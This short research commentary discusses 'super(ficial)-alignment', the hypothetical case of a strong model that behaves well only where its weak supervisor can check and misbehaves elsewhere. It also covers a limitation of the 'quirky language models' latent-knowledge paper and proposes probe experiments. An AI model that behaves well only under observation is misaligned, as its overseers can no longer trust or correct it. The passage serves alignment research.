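*Super(ficial)-alignment* raises the concern that a strong model might behave well in the areas its weak supervisor knows about and misbehave elsewhere. Training on correct labels from such a supervisor would not change the misbehaviour.

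"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" acknowledges that it did not test a model that never uses a truthful mechanism, only one that happens to agree with the truth wherever people can check. A real model might work this way, but the paper's probes learned from prompts in which the model was truthful. The paper suggests building quirky models with more natural supervision, such as people's preferences between answers, and with nothing in the prompt to indicate whether a label is reliable. Researchers could then test whether a probe catches the cases in which the model is repeating a labeller's mistake.
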